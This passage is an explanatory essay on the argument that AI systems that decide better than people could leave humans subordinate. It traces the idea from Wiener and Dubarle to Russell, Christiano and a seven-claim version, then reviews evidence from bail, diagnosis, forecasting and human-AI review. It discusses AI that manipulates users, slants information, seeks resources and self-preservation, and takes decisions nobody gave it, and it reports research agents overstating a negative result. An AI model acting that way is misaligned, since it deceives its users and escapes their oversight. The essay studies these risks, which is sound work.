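# Superhuman decision-making by machines and the risk of human subordination

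## The argument and where it comes from

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have described several dangers, one of which is that people could become subordinate to machines that make better decisions than they do. Software is improving at choices that matter, such as whom to lend to, where to invest and what to build. According to the argument, people will hand over such choices because the results are better, and in time they will become subordinate to the software and to whoever runs it. The machines need not be conscious or revolt for this to happen. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer, but the version that lays it out premise by premise dates from 2024.

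### Decisions, delegation and operators

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a £10,000 loan. If she repays, the bank earns £800 in interest, and if she defaults, it loses £6,000. A loan officer who puts the chance of default at 5% expects a gain of 0.95 × 800 − 0.05 × 6,000 = £460, and lends. At 15%, the officer expects a loss of £220 and refuses. From here on, a *decision* means a choice among options, made by combining predictions of what each would lead to with a valuation of those results. In this example, the officer predicts the chance of default and values only the bank's own gains and losses.

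*Delegation* is letting another person or system make a decision on one's behalf, whether or not one can still reverse it. The bank's owners delegate when they hire the loan officer, and again when they buy a program that estimates the risk and issues the answer. Such a program is a *decision system*, meaning software that makes or recommends decisions. The term covers both a scoring formula with ten inputs and an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps by itself.

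The *operator* is the person or body that runs a decision system and can set or change its objective, which here is the bank. On the figures above, the program lends to anyone whose risk of default is below about 11.8%. If the managers decide to count a satisfied customer as worth a further £400, the threshold rises to about 16.7%, and the program approves some people it previously refused, even though its predictions are the same. The applicant has delegated nothing, but the bank's delegation determines whether she gets a loan. A person can therefore become subject to a decision system without choosing to use one.

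*Superhuman decision-making* means choosing options that serve a stated objective in a given domain better than the choices of the best available people would. A program can be superhuman at profitable lending and useless at everything else. It can also be superhuman at pursuing an objective that loan applicants or the public have good reason to dislike.

### Dubarle, Wiener and the machine for governing

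Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Cybernetics* in October 1948, which named a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. On 28 December, the newspaper *Le Monde* published a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican theologian with a strong interest in logic. Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine à gouverner* that hardly any machine in the world could yet be called a computer, and that France had none. Dubarle's text, available in full in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), nevertheless grouped the new calculators with anti-aircraft predictors, chess players and an imagined automatic postal bank. All of them gather and process information to produce knowledge or a decision.

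Dubarle then imagined a political use for such machines. A machine could collect figures on production and markets and work out, from people's average psychology and the measures open to a government, how the situation would probably develop. Extended to all political decisions, this would be a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing, which he thought might make up for the obvious inadequacy of politicians and their customary institutions. He took the mechanism from John von Neumann's theory of games, the mathematics of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. The machine would make the State the best-informed player in every field and the sole coordinator of all the partial decisions. Every other player would then have to cooperate with the plan or face almost immediate ruin. The State could enforce this through its moves in the game alone, without outside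 violence.

Dubarle did not think such a machine was close. People change the rules as they play and react to each result, so forecasts of their behavior are unstable; he cited the Gallup poll's failure in the election Harry Truman had just won. As far as he could judge, the game could be made stable only if most players were unaware enough for the informed ones to exploit them, or if players were willing enough to leave matters to one or a few leaders, arbitrarily privileged for the sake of stability. The second condition is delegation on the scale of a whole society. Dubarle feared it would end in a political Leviathan (Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state) that would make Hobbes's own seem like a joke. He soon became less worried. By September 1950, Triclot recounts, he was writing in the journal *Esprit* that the resources for scientifically effective government had barely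 begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

Wiener discussed the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where he distinguished two dangers that the idea of a governing machine combines. He thought the machine was far too crude to act with anything like a person's independent purpose, so he did not expect it to take power over humanity by itself. But he thought a person or group might use such machines, though helpless on their own, to increase their control over everybody else. He added that political leaders could do much the same without machines, through techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had conceived them. The bank's program is a modest example of a group using a machine to increase its control over others, since the bank holds the power over the applicant.

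Ten years later he was less confident that the machines were helpless. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that people can interfere with a machine at any time because they made it. As evidence, he cited checkers programs that kept a record of past games, stopped now and then to work out which weighting of factors such as pieces gained and mobility best fitted the games won, and then played on with the new weighting. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could play markedly better than the person who had programmed it.

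Many of Wiener's conclusions concerned time. People may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does but take longer to understand it than the machine takes to finish, so their criticism comes too late. An overseer who can switch the machine off still needs enough information to know when to do so. Wiener compared lacking this information to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients with healthy muscles cannot stand because the brain receives no signals about the body's position. The owner of a bottle factory programmed to maximize output may go bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on a war game could lose the country while winning on points if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants.

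Wiener also described a problem that does not depend on speed. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Wiener supposed that many clever Greek philosophers enslaved to less intelligent Romans must have directed their masters' actions instead of obeying their wishes. This is an analogy, and a board game is weak evidence for a claim about government or war. Wiener also thought that for a long time there would always be some level at which the brain was better than machines, though that level might keep rising.

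### Russell and Christiano in 2014

The argument took its present shape in two short pieces from the second half of 2014. In November, Edge.org ran a discussion of "the myth of AI", and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, contributed a reply, *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014). He set consciousness aside and identified the main concern as "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

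Quality has an exact meaning here. A utility function gives every outcome *o* a number U(*o*) for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all the outcomes it might have, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The loan officer's calculation was an example with two possible outcomes. In this sense, a machine makes better decisions when it is better at finding the action with the highest expected utility, whatever its utility function rewards.

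*Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, sets out two problems. The utility function may not match the values of the human race, which are very hard to pin down. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task, whatever that is. Russell explained the first problem by noting that a system maximising an objective that depends on only some of the variables it adjusts will often push the others to extreme values. Wiener's bottle factory is an example. Its objective included output but not unsold stock, so the stock grew until the owner was ruined. Better optimisation does not solve this problem, and a more capable factory would have ruined him sooner.

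Russell worries about a machine that decides well by the wrong standard. Three months earlier, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, had addressed how such a machine would come to make the decisions. Christiano (2014), in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, predicted faster economic growth, falling human wages, and a future no longer shaped by human values alone. He based the last prediction on the observation that many processes now change the world, from erosion to the accumulation of rubbish, but very few are directed at a goal, and nearly all of those are people pursuing what they want. Automated decision-making could add another goal-directed process.

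Christiano's example was PepsiCo. A company can already pursue goals in a way that no individual would, but it is kept in check because it consists of people whom the law requires to serve other people's interests. Under autonomous management, a company might keep making profits, which are useful to society as a means, in pursuit of ends that nobody values. Christiano then remarked that direct human control becomes harder as machines do nearly all productive work, "including management, investment, and the design of new machines", a point that later writers have taken up.

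Christiano thought the obvious reply, that people could keep making every goal-oriented decision with the help of ever better assistants, would become increasingly implausible as the economy grew. Some minority of 7 billion people would have to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, more than a thousand apiece, and later ten times as many, while machines pulled further ahead at planning and making decisions. The AI systems that people left alone would outnumber and outperform those they managed closely. Christiano said this part of his post was more speculative than the rest, and that coordination by regulators or researchers was most likely to prevent this outcome. He also thought it was the most important of the three in the long run.

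### The argument in seven claims

In 2024, Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart turned these materials into a list of premises. The first five claims below are slightly reworded from AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). Two more claims complete the argument.

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
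2. People will therefore give AI systems most of the decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems will also come to make decisions that nobody gave them, because their skill at deciding lets them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, the future will be bad by human values.
6. Control will pass to the few who operate the systems.
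7. This danger is larger than the others that people fear from AI.

AI Impacts lists Christiano and two other AI risk researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo, among the people who probably endorse the five-step version, and reports that Young is on average 80% confident of these attributions. Cotra compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no trusted adult to help tell honest applicants from those who only seem honest. Her analogy relates to the second claim, since the child has to delegate to somebody. Ngo described AI assistants that receive more and more responsibility until they effectively control large corporations. His example relates to both the second and third claims, because the assistants also manipulate their users and slant the information they provide.

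Wiener made the sixth claim in 1950, and it reappears in current work on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. The seventh claim goes further than Russell, who ranked the quality of a machine's decisions above consciousness as a reason for concern. That ranking doesn't settle how decision quality compares with other risks, such as terrorists using AI to build a weapon.

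Claims 1 to 3 together lead to the condition in claim 4, that AI systems make most decisions. Claim 2 covers decisions that people hand over willingly, often for good reasons in each case. Recent writers call a loss of human influence that happens in this piecemeal way *gradual disempowerment*. Claim 3 covers decisions that people meant to keep. The word "better" in claim 1 can be read broadly. AI Impacts allows that the argument may work if AI systems are superior in quality of thought, cost or speed, and only the first of these is superhuman decision-making as defined above. A program that judged loans exactly as well as a loan officer, at a thousandth of the cost, might still take over the officer's work.

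The first three claims are empirical forecasts about what software will be able to do, what people and firms will do with it, and how it will then behave. Claim 1 also raises a conceptual question, because one decision is better than another only relative to some objective, and people agree on the objective more readily for decisions about loans than for decisions about war.

Claim 4 is mainly conceptual. If an owner lets a manager make every decision but can dismiss the manager at any time, whether the owner has lost control depends first on what control is, and only then on whether the dismissal would work in practice. AI Impacts lists one key counterargument, which bears on this claim: people do not generally seem to become disempowered by owning software far superior to them, even if it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their will.

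Claim 5 judges a future outside human control by a moral standard, but what that future would contain is a matter of fact, so the claim is not true by definition. Christiano thought the change would probably be for the worse, but he allowed that machines might share human values or have other worthwhile ones.

Claim 6 is also empirical, a forecast of who will own and direct the systems, and it is in tension with claim 4. If the operators hold control, some people have kept it, so "people" in claim 4 has to mean most people rather than humanity as a whole. Alternatively, a defender could treat the two claims as stages, in which control passes first to the operators and humans later lose it entirely. Claim 7 is both empirical and moral, since it depends on how likely each danger is and how bad each would be. Someone could accept all the other claims and still reject this one, for example by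 holding that a pandemic engineered with the help of AI is both more likely and worse.

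## When a machine decides better than a person

The argument's first claim is that AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions. This treats predicting outcomes and deciding between them as one ability. A program may predict outcomes better than any expert, but whether it also decides better depends on how one values those outcomes, and people who agree on every prediction can still disagree about their value.

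### Prediction and valuation in a bail decision

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Let *p* be the chance that the defendant commits an offence if released, *L* the cost of that offence, and *D* the cost of detaining someone who would have done nothing wrong. Release has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Detention has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*, ignoring the cost of jailing people who would in fact have offended. Detention is therefore the cheaper choice when

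*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

If a court regards an offence as four times as bad as a needless detention (*L* = 4*D*), it should detain anyone whose risk exceeds 20%. If it regards the two as equally bad (*L* = *D*), the threshold is 50%. The bank's threshold for refusing a loan is calculated the same way, as 800 / (800 + 6,000), or about 11.8%.

Two hypothetical courts judge the same 100 defendants, and both correctly estimate that each defendant has a 30% risk of offending. Releasing all of them would lead to about 30 offending, while jailing all of them would mean about 70 needless detentions. The stricter court sets *L* = 4*D*. By its count, release does 120*D* of harm and detention does 70*D*, so it jails everyone. The more lenient court sets *L* = *D*, which lowers the harm from release to 30*D*, so it jails nobody. The courts predict equally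 well, and no data on reoffending could show which of them decides better. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, likewise calls the choice of a threshold normative rather than empirical.

One can sometimes compare two decision makers without settling their values. Suppose a judge and a machine each jail the same number of people from the same group, and fewer of the people the machine releases go on to offend. The group contains a fixed number of would-be offenders, so the machine must have jailed more of them and fewer harmless people. Because it made fewer errors of both kinds, the machine did better whatever the ratio of *L* to *D*, provided that all offences count alike and all needless detentions count alike.

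### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways of making predictions about a person from the same facts. Grove and Meehl later defined both methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, someone thinks about the facts informally and perhaps discusses them with colleagues, while the mechanical method uses an equation or another fixed procedure. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two on questions such as who would succeed in training, break parole or recover from a psychosis. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

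*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, combined the results of 136 comparisons between clinicians and mechanical prediction in health and human behavior. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

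Formulas outperform people partly because they are consistent, giving the same fact the same weight every time. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who has studied bail, notes that judges vary widely in how they treat the same type of defendant, and that a single judge varies from day to day. People seem to be better at gathering information than at combining it, and a formula can use ratings that only a person could supply.

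These results support the first claim less than they may seem to. The clinicians were mostly ordinary practitioners, but superhuman decision-making means deciding better than the best available people. The studies also scored only predictions, not decisions about how to act on them.

### Judges against algorithms

To compare a machine with a bail judge, researchers need to know what each defendant would do if released. They can see this only for defendants whom judges released. Computer scientists call this the *selective-labels problem*, where a label is the recorded outcome that a program learns from. Suppose a judge jails a man because of a threatening outburst in court, which no database records. A program given only his age and past arrests gives him the same score as calmer defendants who went free and did no harm. An analyst who trusted the score would wrongly conclude that the judge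 had been too strict.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using records of about 750,000 defendants in New York City. They trained a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They then made use of the way courts assign cases to judges, which is more or less random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

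Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, count as jailed the 10 defendants the program scores as riskiest, and count the offences committed by the other 80. They know every outcome because the lenient judge released all 80. If these 80 commit fewer offences than the 80 the strict judge released, the program has chosen better than the strict judge at the same rate of detention.

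This method works only for adding detentions, because the data don't include what jailed defendants would have done if released. For their main estimates, Kleinberg and colleagues inferred those outcomes from released defendants with similar records and tested how much the results depended on this step. They estimated that the program could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, which was the risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

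The study's result does not depend on the ratio of *L* to *D*, because the study held either detention or crime fixed, but it does depend on whether the program predicted the right thing. A judge who looks worse at preventing missed court dates may have been trying to prevent violence or avoid racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues checked both possibilities and still found gains. In separate work that supports this finding, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct.

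A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a very different result. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied 1,891 hearings at which a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without depositing money. In about half of the hearings, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score based on nine factors. In the other hearings, the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation about 30% of the time. When they differed, the tool was usually harsher. It recommended cash bail in 195 cases where the judge chose a signature bond, and a signature bond in 89 cases where the judge chose cash bail.

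The tool never made decisions by itself in the trial, and the outcomes of cases with cash bail again raised the selective-labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the range of error rates consistent with the data, whatever the missing outcomes might have been. Even so, the tool alone misclassified significantly more defendants than the judge, both for missed court dates and for new violent crime. Replacing the judge with a large language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots, also gave worse results.

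Different values could explain part of this difference. A misclassification rate counts a needless demand for bail and a missed offence as equally bad, which means setting *L* = *D*. A harsh tool tends to score poorly on that measure, and a court that set *L* = 4*D* would weigh the same errors differently. The trial also tested a much simpler tool than the one in New York, in a single county and on interim data. But courts use that tool, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues simulated the effects of one that no court had adopted.

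The instruments now in use are not especially accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools whose AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who offends than to one who doesn't offend, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They found only one deployed instrument that used advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board. More complex methods may add little because the records contain few variables, such as age, charges and criminal history.

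A tool with a good AUC can still lead to bad decisions, because AUC measures only how well the tool ranks people by risk. If a tool ranked every defendant correctly but reported twice their true risk, a court that jailed everyone above 20% would jail people whose true risk was just over 10%. A decision rule based on a threshold needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies report calibration, and the results of comparisons between machines and judges are mixed overall.

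### Diagnosis and hiring

Medicine has produced some of the largest reported gaps between AI and professionals. In 2025, Harsha Nori and colleagues tested a system that coordinates language models on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of them correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of where AI has overtaken experts, gives several reasons to discount the gap. The journal's cases are selected for being extreme. The physicians were generalists and were not allowed to search for information or consult colleagues. The researchers also had ties to Microsoft, whose system they were testing.

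More ordinary cases would be a fairer comparison, though the available samples can be very small. *A Super-Learner with Large Language Models for Medical Emergency Advising* (2025) reports tests of several language models, and a combination of them, on 420 real emergencies. Twelve experienced emergency physicians read 10 of the same cases and were right 41% of the time on average. That average could have been very different with another 10 cases. The doctors in both studies also worked from written material, whereas a doctor in a hospital also has to decide what to ask, what to examine and which test is worth the delay.

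Hiring also has the selective-labels problem, since an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done. One experiment avoided part of this problem by changing only who conducted the interview. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still employed after 30 days. This is good evidence that a machine can gather information for hiring decisions at least as well as a recruiter can. But the experiment did not test whether a machine can choose whom to hire, and staying for a month is a limited measure of a good employee.

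### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments avoid several of these problems. People and machines answer the same questions about future events, such as whether an American state will restrict the construction of data centres, and nobody can have memorized the answers because they do not exist yet. All forecasts are judged against the same outcomes, and calibration counts towards the score.

Professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems in February 2026, when Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs forecasting contests, projected that AI would overtake its professionals by the middle of 2027. The gap seems to have closed sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems matched *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth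 among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

This is the closest the evidence here comes to showing superhuman performance at real-world prediction, because the human entrants included some of the best people available. The evidence is still limited. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares the tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. Parity in the July analysis meant that the institute could not statistically distinguish the AI systems from the skilled humans. One season's ranking also depends partly on luck.

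Deciding also requires a different kind of forecast from the one most tournaments test. The formula for expected utility uses P(*o* | *a*), the probability of an outcome given an action. Most tournament questions ask for P(*o*), the probability that something will happen, whatever anyone does. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, treats the step from predicting events to predicting the effects of actions as unproven. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

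Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to choose. Central banks tend to cut interest rates when they expect a recession, so a forecaster who learns that a bank will cut rates next month will think a recession more likely, even if the cut itself makes one less likely. The bank needs to know what the cut would cause. Similarly, a judge deciding on bail needs to know what this defendant would do if released, and the people whom judges chose to release are an imperfect guide.

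### Open-ended work and rare failures

Some research decisions have no score to aim at, such as which hypothesis is worth testing, what evidence would settle it and when to give up on an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on these choices with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one agent working on each question. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

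The agents did all of the engineering without human help, though 9 of the researchers' 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents' early hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, so most of their problems arose later. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other dropped its hypotheses after a few failed experiments and wrote a paper claiming a negative result. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called that inference "a huge leap". Automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. Both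 finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had their own preferred answers to the questions, knew that an AI had written the papers. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to repeat the work with newer models. Their evidence so far suggests that an AI can be much better at carrying out a plan than at choosing one.

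METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports the length of task that a system completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This 50% time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. However, someone who hands over a decision without checking it will usually want a success rate above 50%. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% horizon. With a horizon of 10 hours, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes.

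The formula makes the 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. Margondai and colleagues, citing an analysis of METR's data by the philosopher Toby Ord, put it at roughly a quarter. The horizon for near-perfect reliability is far shorter and much less certain. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful when a person can easily recognise a good result, such as a computer program that passes its tests. Failures matter much more when a decision takes effect at once, as with a large payment. Fast doubling will lengthen all of these horizons, but the gap between them will remain as long as failures follow this pattern.

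A high average can also hide failures on unusual cases. In Meehl's famous example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has broken his leg. Anyone would overrule the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs. Language models can read about the leg, so they are less vulnerable to this mistake than a scoring formula, but they have had trouble with other kinds of unfamiliar problems. When researchers released ARC-AGI-2, a set of novel visual puzzles, in 2025, the leading AI systems scored under 5%, while people solved 62% of the puzzles they attempted.

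Such results go out of date quickly, and Margondai and colleagues observe that the human advantage has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next. Rare cases remain hard to test with any model, because a test contains few of them and a system can fail on most of them while doing very well overall. If the rare cases are also the ones where mistakes do the most harm, as in banking or air defence, the system with the better average score is not necessarily the better decision maker.

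### Calculation and judgment

Three management scholars, Christine Moser, Frank den Hond and Dirk Lindebaum, raise an objection that would hold even if machines scored better. In *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, they argue that people who rely on AI decisions are replacing judgment with calculation, and they fear that what is right will come to mean whatever answer a calculation gives. In their view, judgment considers the social and historical context of a decision and has a moral dimension because it draws on imagination, reflection and empathy as well as reasoning. A bail judge using such judgment might notice that a defendant would lose custody of her child if jailed, or might ask whether jail is a decent response to her offence at all.

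As far as prediction is concerned, the evidence goes against the objection. Meehl's clinicians were free to use imagination and empathy, but they rarely beat the formulas. Telling the Future accepts that AI systems have worse judgment than people because they lack the tacit knowledge that comes from living. But it suggests that forecasters often use judgment as a substitute for analysis that would take too long. An AI system can do a week of a forecaster's analysis in half an hour, so it may predict better than a wise person without being wise. For example, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one tournament question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another.

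The objection is much stronger when it concerns valuation, because no record of past cases contains the correct ratio of *L* to *D*. Every judge already applies some ratio, since a judge who jails people at a 20% risk is acting as if *L* = 4*D*. Writing the ratio down at least allows others to challenge it, which is a real advantage of explicit rules over unexplained discretion. This supports stating values openly, but it gives no reason to think that a machine would choose better ones. Somebody still has to set the ratio and decide whether losing custody of a child should raise *D*.

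Defenders of the first claim can accept all of this, since Russell's idea of a better decision doesn't specify the objective. But in practice, a recommendation to jail or release someone combines a prediction with a value judgment. A court that adopts the tool for its predictions also adopts its value judgment, even if no one there has examined it.

### Where superiority is shown, not shown or not measurable

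The evidence that machines decide better than people is strongest where people agree on the objective, the same choice recurs often and the results are soon known. Chess is the extreme case, as the rules define winning completely and programs have beaten the best players for two decades. Next come formulas that use a fixed set of facts to make predictions about patients and parolees, although these beat typical professionals and did so by a modest margin. Machine forecasts of public events are now about as good as those of the best human forecasters. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy such forecasts, according to one of Preseen's founders in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A fund's goal is to make money, so it can turn a better forecast into a better decision without much argument over values.

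A larger group of decisions could be measured, but nobody has yet shown that machines make them better than people do. These include decisions about bail, hiring and the direction of a research project, the diagnosis of patients in a real clinic, and much professional work. In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experienced professionals compare AI work with that of human experts on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. According to Margondai and colleagues, the best model of 2025 matched or beat the experts on just under half of the tasks. Performance had roughly tripled in one model generation, so newer models may already have passed half. But the graders judged finished work, such as a report or a plan, and would not have seen the results of acting on it.

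For some of the most consequential decisions, it is hard to see how anyone could measure whether a machine decides better than a person. A government that goes to war never finds out what peace would have brought, it cannot repeat the choice, and its citizens disagree about which results would count as success. The same is true of adopting a new constitution or deciding to stop developing a technology. Some of the forecasts that go into such a choice can be scored, and AI forecasts are starting to reach governments. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Mantic, a forecasting company, has worked for the British government. A good record on those forecasts would be a reason to consult the machine about what is likely to happen, but it would not show that the machine should make the choice. If a government let it do so, nobody could check afterwards whether it had chosen better than people would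 have.

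## What a human check adds to a better machine

The usual reply to the argument is that a person should review each of the machine's decisions and be able to override it, an arrangement called a *human check*. A court can then use a risk score, and a bank a lending program, as long as a judge or loan officer has the final say. If such checks work, people can use machines that decide better than they do without becoming subordinate to them. But a reviewer can also override good decisions, and a better machine makes fewer bad ones for the reviewer to correct.

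### When an override raises accuracy

Suppose a machine makes the right decision with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of its errors but also overrides a share *f* of its right answers. Together they are right with probability

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*.

This is higher than *a* only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which means that (1 − *a*)*h* must be greater than *af*. The check therefore raises accuracy when

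*f* < *h*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

The more accurate a machine is, the more selective a human reviewer must be for the check to help. If a machine gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right, a reviewer who corrects half of its 100 errors improves the results only if they override fewer than 50 of the right decisions, or about 5.6%. If the machine gets 990 right, the same reviewer corrects five errors and must override fewer than five right decisions, or about 0.5%. A reviewer who overrode 1% of the right decisions would add about ten errors while correcting five.

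The inequality implies that a reviewer improves a machine's results only if the machine's accuracy is below *h*/(*h* + *f*). For example, a reviewer who corrects 50% of errors (*h*) and spoils 5% of right answers (*f*) improves the results of any machine that is right less than about 91% of the time, but worsens those of a more accurate machine.

In a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer who judges every case alone and overrides the machine whenever they disagree is only as accurate as they would be without it. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time and the machine 90%, the pair is right 80% of the time. To improve on the machine, the reviewer has to overrule it in some disagreements, defer to it in others, and choose well between the two. This is easier for someone who knows a fact the machine lacks, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, than for someone who has only the same file as the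 machine.

The inequality also gives all mistakes equal weight. If letting an error through is *k* times as bad as overriding a right answer, the reviewer can make *k* times as many wrong overrides before the check does more harm than good. With *k* = 20, a reviewer who catches half the errors of a machine that is right 99% of the time can override up to about 10% of its right answers. A bank may therefore be right to phone customers before releasing very large payments, even if nearly all of the calls are unnecessary.

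### Experiments on people working with AI

Researchers call it *augmentation* when a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, and *synergy* when they do better than either would alone. If the machine is already better than the person, adding a human reviewer improves decisions only if the combination achieves synergy.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64, but did 0.23 worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever did better.

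The average combined two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the studies mostly tested a human check.

One group of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people working alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice only 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust their own judgment. If so, a human check works best where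 people are already better than the machine.

Margondai and colleagues point out that most of these experiments predate modern language models and used much simpler systems. A successor published in October 2026 covers generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with their earlier set. As before, people using AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

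The second figure is much less certain than the first. It rests on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone and so can't show whether the person improved on it. About 94% of the variation among these results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to 0.20.

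AI agents also did nearly all the searching for papers and extracting of numbers. An auditing agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of their decisions on which abstracts to keep and 83% of those on full papers. It found no incorrect averages or sample sizes in a further 30 papers. The researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a proper test of reliability.

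The shortfall is also a poor measure of what is lost by keeping a reviewer, because the comparison picks the better partner after the results are in, whereas an employer has to choose beforehand. In a small experiment, the partner that comes out ahead has probably had some luck too. Even so, two largely separate bodies of research do not support the idea that a person with the final say generally improves on a stronger machine.

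### Counting the same evidence twice

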